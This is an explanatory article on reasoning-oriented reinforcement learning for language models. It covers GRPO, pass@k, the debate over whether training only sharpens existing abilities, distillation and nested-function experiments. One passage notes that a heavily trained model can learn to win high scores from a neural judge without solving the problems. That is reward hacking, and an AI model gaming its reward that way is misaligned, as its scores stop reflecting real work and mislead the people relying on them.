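# Reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning in language models: performance ceilings, compositional tasks and generalisation

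## What reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning is and how its effects are measured

Reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning is a late stage of training a large language model. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or logic, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method to a model it had not first fine-tuned on worked solutions.

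Researchers agree that this training raises test scores. They disagree about whether the model can now solve problems that were out of its reach before, or only solves more reliably the problems it could already solve now and then, which they call sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, draw a contrast with game-playing systems, which discovered their own strategies through reinforcement learning. If training only sharpens, the gains should stop once the model is reliable on everything it could already do, whereas training that adds abilities has no such obvious stopping point.

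### From base model to checked answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Pretraining sets the probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

The base model is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study. It is sometimes only pretrained, but often it has also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained on example requests with good responses. Yue and colleagues start from pretrained models in mathematics but mostly from instruction-tuned ones in programming, where reinforcement learning on a pretrained model tends to be unstable. Comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning therefore depend on what training the base model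 had already received.

The model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before giving its answer. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the working and the answer. Because the software draws tokens at random, a model given the same problem eight times will usually produce eight different rollouts, and some may be right while others are wrong.

An automatic checker then gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. The checker usually ignores the chain of thought, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still scores 1. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper markers. It avoids using a second neural network to judge reasoning problems, because a model under heavy training can learn to get high scores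 from such a judge without solving the problems.

### One step of GRPO

The commonest algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes as a de facto standard. One step on one problem starts with a group of rollouts, 16 of them in *DeepSeek-R1* and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The checker scores each one, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

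advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with negative ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. Many versions also penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

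If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two large upward pushes balance the six small downward ones. If 7 of 8 are correct, the wrong rollout gets about −2.65 and each correct one only +0.38. The rarer outcome always carries more weight per rollout.

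Now suppose that all 8 are wrong. The mean is 0, every score equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. If all 8 are right, the mean is 1 and the advantages are again zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and the software treats the resulting zero over zero as zero.) Neither group gives any learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They also prove a compact formula for the update when k of G rollouts are correct:

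update = σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average direction of parameter change that would make the correct rollouts more probable, and s₋ is the same for the wrong ones. σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For a group of 8 rollouts, it is 0.33 with one success, 0.43 with two, 0.5 with four, and zero when all fail or all succeed.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent (all succeed or all fail) with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For 8 rollouts, this is under 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, about 66 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, 92 per cent at 1 per cent, and over 99 per cent at one in a thousand. With 64 rollouts, the figure for the 1 per cent problem falls to about 53 per cent. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed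 ones. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

So training on a problem with p equal to zero does not help the model solve it, however long the run. The main mechanical argument for sharpening is that the algorithm can only strengthen successes that turn up by chance. However, all problems share the same parameters, so an update from an easier problem can raise p above zero on a harder one, where mixed groups then begin to appear. How often that happens is an empirical question.

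### Supervised fine-tuning and its relatives

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict, token by token, the text of given solutions. Write π for the model, x for a problem and y for a solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Stripped of refinements, the two objectives are:

SFT: maximise the average of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with x and y both from a fixed dataset

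RL: maximise the average of r(x, y), with x from a dataset, y sampled from π itself, and r the checker's score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on a fixed set of solutions written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own solutions, so the training data change as the model changes.

GRPO also makes use of failures by lowering the probability of wrong rollouts. Ordinary SFT has no way to mark a solution as one to avoid, because it trains the model to copy every solution in its dataset.

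SFT also gives denser feedback than reinforcement learning. It supplies a correct next token at every position, while the checker gives one score for a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens and doesn't show where the mistake was. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and imitating a stronger model to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Similarly, a student model that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes soon reaches contexts that the training texts don't cover.

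Several methods lie between the two. Distillation is SFT on solutions written by another, usually stronger, model. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) samples many solutions from the model, keeps those with the right answer and runs SFT on them. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied RFT to mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* puts these methods into one formula, which multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by a coefficient. For SFT, the coefficient is always 1. For RFT, it is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. For GRPO, it depends on the advantage, which can be negative.

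| Method | Who writes the solutions | What happens to failures | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | People | No role | Every token |
| Distillation | Another model | Usually filtered out | Every token |
| RFT | The starting model, once | Filtered out | One score per rollout decides what to copy |
| GRPO | The current model, continually | Become less likely | One score per rollout |
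| On-policy distillation | The current model, continually | A teacher marks down individual tokens | Every token |

RFT is a useful experimental control for GRPO. Both use the same checker and start from the same model's solutions, so if GRPO does better, the likely reasons are that it samples fresh solutions during training and also uses failed ones. RFT is usually labelled "SFT", which obscures its value as a control because the label also covers training on solutions from other sources, a quite different kind of training.

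The effect of reinforcement learning is rarely easy to isolate in commercial models, because their training combines it with other methods. The full training of *DeepSeek-R1* alternates it with SFT, and the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 model families all use on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Experimenters therefore have to run reinforcement learning separately to measure what it does.

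### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, averaged over single attempts, and it cannot distinguish a problem the model never solves from one it solves once in a hundred tries. A larger k makes that difference measurable.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

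pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.67 here, and on average it comes out too low. The estimate for a whole benchmark is the mean over its problems.

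Pass@k at a large k, often in the hundreds, estimates coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve at all. A problem that the model solves in 1 per cent of attempts contributes 0.01 to pass@1 but about 0.92 to pass@256.

Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that solves each of two test problems 5 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. Yue and colleagues report a pattern of this kind, with base models overtaking their trained versions at large k.

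Coverage has several weaknesses as a measure. Even random tokens would eventually produce a solution if k were large enough, so coverage is meaningful only at values of k that one could actually sample. In mathematics, a wrong chain of thought can reach the right final answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. Passing a full set of code tests by luck is much less likely. Coverage also depends on sampling settings, because more random sampling gives more varied attempts, which helps at large k and hurts at k = 1. Finally, pass@k relies on some way to recognise the correct attempt among the k, which a user with a new problem may not have.

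### Four meanings of "ceiling"

Writers on this subject use "ceiling" for at least four quantities. The most familiar is the single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) at which a model stops improving.

Coverage is also a ceiling in the sense that it limits what sharpening alone could achieve. Yue and colleagues use it this way when they subtract a trained model's pass@1 from its base model's pass@256 and treat the gap as remaining room for improvement. This interpretation assumes that training adds nothing new, which is the point in dispute.

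A model's score can level off as training compute grows. Researchers fit a curve to the scores and estimate its asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never passes. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call this level the "performance ceiling". It is specific to one model and one training recipe, and a different recipe may have a higher ceiling.

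Last, a benchmark has a maximum score, which is 100 per cent, or slightly less if the answer key contains mistakes. It can't reliably distinguish between models that score near this maximum, even if they differ greatly in ability.

A run might level off at 60 per cent on a benchmark where the same model's coverage is 85 per cent. The run is then saturated, meaning that further training barely changes the score, even though the benchmark isn't saturated and the model can solve problems that it usually gets wrong.

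### Kinds of generalisation

If a model improves only on problems like those it was trained on, the result is modest. Experimenters therefore test on out-of-distribution problems, which differ from the training problems in some stated way, and the kind of difference matters a good deal.

Suppose an experiment treats a few operations as atomic, or indivisible, skills, such as converting a bill into another currency, adding tax, splitting the total and rounding up. A composed task chains these operations so that the output of one feeds the next, and its depth is the number of dependent operations. To test greater depth, researchers might train a model on chains of two operations and test it on chains of five. To test new combinations, they keep the depth the same but pair the operations differently. For example, a model that has practised converting then splitting, and adding tax then rounding,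 now has to add tax and then split.

When a problem requires many steps, greater reliability on steps a model can already perform can look like a new ability. If a model gets each operation right half the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a chain of twenty operations about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for pass@k to detect at any realistic k. If its accuracy on each operation rises to 99 per cent, it will complete about 82 per cent of such chains. Some of the disagreement over sharpening may therefore depend on whether ability is measured on individual steps or whole problems.

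A test with changed rules keeps the task but alters what counts as correct, for example by rounding down where the training problems rounded up. A model that has learned the old rule as a habit will fail, even though the new problem is no harder. Tests on other subjects differ most from the training material. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics and test them on twelve sets of tasks that include science, action planning and multilingual reasoning. A gain on these tests could come from better reasoning, or just from stating the answer in the form the checker expects.

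## Base models that overtake their trained versions when given many attempts

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, the base model should catch up with its trained version once both get enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training, for k up to 1,024. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually moved ahead once k reached the tens or hundreds. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025 and set off much of the dispute over sharpening.

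### Models, benchmarks and sampling settings

The mathematics experiments used base models that had only been pretrained: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that trained them with GRPO on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, that do well on AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

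For programming, the researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model before and after training on 12,000 coding problems. They also tested DeepCoder-14B, which started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In addition, they trained a vision-language model on geometry problems with diagrams.

Yue and colleagues sampled all models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. A temperature below 1 favours the more likely tokens, and the top-p setting excludes the least likely ones, which together hold about 5 per cent of the probability. They left out the worked examples that experimenters often include in a pretrained model's prompt, so that the base and trained models got the same prompt. Without these examples, the base models often produced badly formatted or senseless text. Some of the trained models' lead at k = 1 may therefore come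 from learning to present an answer properly.

### How two curves cross

The widest gap that Yue and colleagues single out is on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions and free-form answers, where the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The coding and visual tests gave similar curves.

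In the earlier example, training changed the success rates on two problems from 5 per cent each to 90 per cent on one and zero on the other. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, and the trained model's is (1 − 0.1ᵏ)/2, which can't exceed 50 per cent. The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 14.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 50.0% |
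| 13 | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 14 onwards. The two models' pass@k curves can only cross like this if training has lowered the success rate on at least one problem, because a model that does at least as well on every problem also has at least as high a pass@k at every k. But pass@k is an average over problems, so a crossing doesn't rule out gains on other problems. The curves could also cross if the trained model learned to solve three new problems but lost the ability to solve five old ones.

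Yue and colleagues list the AIME 2024 problems that each model solved at least once. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In part of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the trained model solved one problem that the base model did not, but failed on four that the base model solved.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, offer an explanation for the losses, based on small models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They sampled 256 answers per question before and after GRPO. Of the test questions that the smaller base model had answered correctly only one to four times, 61 per cent stayed in that range after training and 17 per cent dropped to zero. Of the questions it had answered correctly 65 to 128 times, 83 per cent moved into a higher range.

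Their explanation is that the model usually fails every attempt at a hard question, so only the easier questions in the batch affect the update. Changes that help with those questions can make the rare correct solution to the hard one even rarer. The numbers fit this explanation, but Kim and colleagues didn't test it, for example by removing the easy questions.

### Six algorithms and longer runs

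The effect might come from a particular algorithm, so Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms: PPO (an older method that GRPO simplifies), GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 similar held-out ones, with MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, as an out-of-distribution test.

The six algorithms performed similarly, raising pass@1 on the 821 test problems from 10.2 per cent to between 23.8 and 28.1 per cent. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1 per cent, 41 percentage points above the best algorithm's pass@1. Yue and colleagues count this gap as room for improvement.

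The crossing itself is barely visible in this experiment. Pass@256 on the similar problems lay between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent after training, with three algorithms slightly above the base model. On MATH500 all six finished above it, by at most 1.2 points, or six problems. The losses appeared when the GRPO run went on for longer:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
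|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the similar problems rose by about 3 points while coverage fell by more than 4 points. Coverage fell even on the training problems. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

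The original abstract concludes that current training "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". A later version replaces "does not" with "rarely", and Yue and colleagues also write in their conference slides that the gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary". The weaker wording suits their data better, given the new coding problem. The slides also report the same outcome in a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a mid-2025 model then close to the frontier.

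### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues go further than counting solved problems. They argue that the trained model's solutions already lie within the base model's range, and their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a solution of T tokens to a problem x,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A model's perplexity on a text is low when it assigns the text high probability. For each of two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained one, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. Its perplexity on the trained model's solutions matched the lower part of the range for its own, which means the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model.

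Two problems are a small sample, and a more serious weakness is that perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one decisive step that the base model would take once in 10,000 tries, that step raises the perplexity of the whole text by less than 1 per cent. A solution can therefore have low perplexity under the base model even if it depends on a step that the model almost never takes.

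Evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning changes the quality of a model's typical solutions. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct solutions (rejection fine-tuning), and test accuracy rose only from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent. When they fine-tuned the same model on correct solutions from its GRPO-trained version, accuracy rose to 74.2 per cent, close to the trained model's 74.8 per cent. They infer that reinforcement learning produced solutions that were absent from the base model's distribution. That inference seems too strong, because they used at most eight correct base-model solutions per question. The result shows that the usual solutions improved, but the base model may already have been able to produce the better kind at a low probability.

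### Distillation, which can widen coverage

Yue and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can give a model reasoning patterns from its teacher that it didn't already have.

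*DeepSeek-R1* directly compares reinforcement learning with distillation at a larger scale. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems. It also fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024 and 57.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0 and 40.2 per cent for the model trained directly with reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller on MATH500, at 94.3 against 91.6 per cent, where high scores left less room for a difference.

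These are single-attempt scores, so they don't directly measure coverage. The teacher also owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning on a far larger model. DeepSeek concludes that copying a strong teacher works better for a small model, and takes less compute, than training it with reinforcement learning, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

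What the teacher passes on also matters. Kim and colleagues distilled a small model using only questions it could already answer at least occasionally. Overall accuracy rose, but coverage did not meaningfully improve, and accuracy on the hardest questions fell, much as it did under reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's publicly released distilled model did gain coverage, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. That is plausible, but the two training sets also differed in size and variety, which could explain the difference too.

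### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so they can be guessed. A program that picks one at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being right on each attempt. Its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64 per cent. A base model doesn't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on AIME needn't mean that it can solve the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, applies the usual pass@k formula to this stricter count. They use an 8-billion-parameter language model, distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1, to check each chain of thought several times.

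Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@K to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised the solutions. On MATH500 and another competition set, AMC23, the two models differed little at large k, and on Minerva the trained model did not improve. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to DAPO's training problems, which were all mathematics with integer answers.

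They also offer a reason why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, p the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. If the group is large, the average GRPO advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

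With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning even though the checker doesn't evaluate it. This holds only if α is larger than β and the group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never solves. The result is compatible with sharpening, in which correct reasoning the model could already produce becomes more common.

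The effect is also limited in practice. After 400 steps of Wen and colleagues' own DAPO run, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but for the median question the judge accepted only about 70 per cent of the reasoning behind the correct answers. Once every answer in a group is correct, GRPO provides no signal for fixing the flawed reasoning that remains.

Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand in case the models had guessed the right answers. On GSM8K, they examined the questions that each model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. There were 25 such questions for each model. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its questions, and the trained model did so for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest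 of those, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6.

These checks answer the objection fairly well for school word problems. For AIME they cover too few problems to settle much, and they concern a 7-billion-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues studied a 32-billion-parameter one with different training. The opposing evidence depends on an automatic judge. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its rejections and agreed with them, but if the judge favours the trained model's writing style, running it several times won't remove the bias. The base model's 9-point lead on Minerva is harder to attribute to guessing, because the free-form answers are difficult to guess and the lead appeared at only 128 attempts.

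Results on coding tasks also disagree, and guessing can't explain why, since incorrect programs rarely pass by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their trained versions at large k. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained from a distilled model, on six versions of LiveCodeBench and found that it stayed ahead of its starting model on most of them. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead because of its results on medium and hard problems. The choice of starting model or training recipe probably explains the disagreement, but nobody in this debate varied them one at a time.

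### Less varied attempts

Pass@k favours models with varied output. A model that makes 100 different attempts has more chances to be right than one that repeats the same approach 100 times, even if that approach is better than any of the first model's. Training usually makes output less varied, so pass@k could fall even as the model's best reasoning improves.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's because its output is less random. They raised the trained model's temperature until the entropy of its output, a measure of randomness, matched the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC23. The trained model's pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so they conclude that lost randomness explains only part of the drop.

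However, two models with the same entropy may not give equally varied answers. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured entropy separately for individual tokens and for final answers. In DAPO-32B, training raised the average entropy per token from 0.18 to 0.29 but made the answers less varied, lowering their entropy from 1.61 to 0.61. Yue and colleagues' entropy figures appear to be averages per token. If so, their adjusted model could still have given much less varied answers than the base model.

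Coverage is therefore best understood as a property of a model under particular sampling settings. A fall in coverage is still a real disadvantage for anyone who can check many attempts, as with code, but it is weaker evidence that the model has lost the underlying ability.

### Prolonged training on tasks where the base model is weak

Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), argue that earlier experiments stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, on which base models have already been trained heavily. They trained for longer on a wider range of tasks and tried to keep the output varied. Coverage rose markedly on some tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, where the base model had been weak, but they acknowledge that it fell on other tasks.

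Wu and colleagues retested ProRL's models and counted the questions gained and lost. In one comparison, 48 were gained and 175 lost, although a ProRL model kept its lead on three puzzle tasks. Losses outnumbered gains in every overall total for the models they examined. *ProRL* shows that coverage can widen on the kind of task where one would expect it, but it didn't widen on most of what Wu and colleagues measured.

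The base model's weakness on a task seems to be a better guide to whether coverage will rise than the length of training alone. Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its pass@256 on a benchmark of olympiad problems fell from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent over 300 steps. At step 30 the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22; by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, coverage rose at first, then dropped below its starting level. Later experiments suggest the same about base-model weakness. Coverage rose on deeply nested string problems, but moved in both directions after a single run on problems that allow several strategies.

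### The support argument

*The Invisible Leash* also gives a mathematical reason to expect sharpening. Wu and colleagues define a model's support on a problem as the set of correct solutions that it gives a probability above zero. Reinforcement learning updates the model only on solutions it samples, so it can't reward a solution with probability zero. The trained model's support must therefore lie inside the base model's, and in the limit as k goes to infinity, its pass@k can't exceed the base model's. *On the Limits of RLVR*, a workshop abstract with the same argument, presents this as proof that the method is inherently restricted in what it can discover.

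But real language models give every text some probability, however small. Their last layer is a softmax, a function that turns scores into a positive probability for every possible next token. Both models therefore have the same support, namely all correct solutions, so the theorem is still true but doesn't rule any of them out.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, for example one in 10,000. They then prove that a solution below the threshold has, after the next update, a probability of at most

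γ + (1 − γ) eᵝ (τ + √(2δ))

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward, τ is the threshold, and δ limits how far the model has already moved from the base model, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Even with no exploration and β close to zero, the bound on the probability reaches 1 when δ is 0.5, so it no longer restricts anything. Raising the success rate on a problem from 5 to 90 per cent requires a divergence of at least 2.4. The bound is therefore informative only when training has hardly changed the model's behaviour, which excludes the cases of interest.

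Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the crossing curves. With no penalty for drift, ideal training would remove the wrong solutions and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. The trained model would then solve every problem that the base model can solve, on every attempt, so its coverage would not fall. The losses that Wu and colleagues count must therefore have a cause that this idealised analysis leaves out, such as the interference between easy and hard questions that Kim and colleagues describe.

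The argument does describe a practical difficulty, because a solution with a probability of one in a billion won't appear in any feasible number of rollouts. But each round of training samples from a model that earlier rounds have changed, so practice on other problems may make the solution likely enough to be sampled. Experiments on puzzles that the base model never solves test this directly.

### Open problems solved in 2026

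Yue and colleagues ask whether language models have had an "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the Go program that found a move no expert expected. On their project page, they also ask whether reinforcement learning alone could solve open problems. In 2026, AI systems solved some famous open problems in mathematics.

It is now hard to argue that these systems only repeat known solutions. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning contributes, because the systems can also draw on larger pretrained models, supervised fine-tuning and many attempts at each problem. Making many attempts and having a computer check each proof resembles pass@k at a large k, which is where base models do best in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Isolating the contribution of reinforcement learning would require testing a version of the model without it, with the same number of attempts, tools and computing time.

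## Nested string functions: small gains on easy problems, large gains on hard ones

Yue and colleagues compared models on benchmarks where the base model could already solve most problems given enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that reinforcement learning gives a model little incentive to learn anything new on such problems. They therefore built a synthetic task that let them control the model's prior knowledge and the difficulty of each problem. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on nested pairs of functions raised its accuracy from almost zero to about 30 per cent on three nested functions and about 15 per cent on four.

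### Functions with meaningless names

The task is to predict what a piece of code returns. Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 short functions that each change a string in a fixed way, for example by removing its vowels or rotating its characters. They named the functions func_1, func_2 and so on, so that the names don't reveal what the functions do. Each function is an atomic skill, and the depth of a problem is the number of functions nested in it.

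In the first stage of training, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of one function at a time and had it work out the function's output on a string of 3 to 10 characters. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples (rejection fine-tuning, or RFT), so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. Below, "base model" refers to this fine-tuned model.

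In the second stage, the model never sees the function definitions. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained on problems from one and tested on problems from the other. The model had seen every function on its own in the first stage, so the test problems were new combinations of known functions. They trained separate copies of the model with reinforcement learning on single functions, on nested pairs, or on an equal mix of the two. They trained another copy with several rounds of RFT on nested pairs, using the latest version of the model to write the solutions for each round.

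One test problem of depth 3 is func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), which one solves from the inside out:

1. func_2 removes vowels, so "htoek" becomes "htk".
2. func_14 doubles every character, so "htk" becomes "hhttkk".
3. func_10 makes the characters alternately lower and upper case, so "hhttkk" becomes "hHtTkK".

An RFT model applied a single function, remembered its rule wrongly, and answered "hToEk". The model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions left out the doubling and answered "hTk". The model trained on pairs answered correctly, but only after a long, repetitive solution in which it first doubled the letters of the original string and later went back to the correct order.

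### Results by depth

Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy at depth 1 to about 90 per cent but did almost nothing for deeper problems.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at depth 2 | Accuracy at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| RFT on nested pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on nested pairs | 64% | 27% |

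Training on single functions as well as pairs gave similar results, with about 30 per cent accuracy at depth 3. At depth 4, accuracy rose from 1 to about 15 per cent, and there was still some gain at depth 5. In this experiment, the model needed both reinforcement learning and composed problems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a lack of composed training problems also explains a negative result on OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems.

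RFT's failure is surprising because it used the same problems and checker as reinforcement learning. It probably had enough data, too. If each round followed the recipe of the first stage, the model attempted 50,000 problems ten times each. RFT may have failed because it learns nothing from wrong answers. Several of the functions, such as one that drops the last character only when the length is odd, leave many strings unchanged. A solution that skips such a function can still reach the right answer, and RFT trains the model to imitate it like any other correct solution. Reinforcement learning also rewards these solutions, but it makes skipping less likely each time skipping leads to a wrong answer. Running reinforcement learning while ignoring wrong rollouts would test this conjecture.

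### A gap that first widens and then closes

Yuan and colleagues then compared pass@k before and after training on the mix of single functions and pairs. At depths 1 and 2, the base model caught up as k grew, just as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. From depth 3 on, the trained model's lead widened as k grew. At depth 5, it went from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Training on single functions alone left pass@k close to the base model's at almost every depth.

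The gap between the same two models can widen and then close as the number of attempts, k, increases. Suppose that a base model solves a problem on average once in 5,000 attempts and its trained version once in 50. The trained model's chance of solving the problem at least once is higher by 2 percentage points at k = 1, 85 at k = 100, 82 at k = 1,000 and 14 at k = 10,000. Whether a plot shows the gap widening or closing depends on how low the success rates are relative to the number of attempts.

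The curves at depth 5 show that the base model's success rate is very low, but not that it is zero. Yuan and colleagues accept that any reasonable model would succeed with enough attempts, and chose about 1,000 as a practical limit. They define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. By that definition, the trained model has a new skill, even if the base model gave the same solutions some tiny probability.

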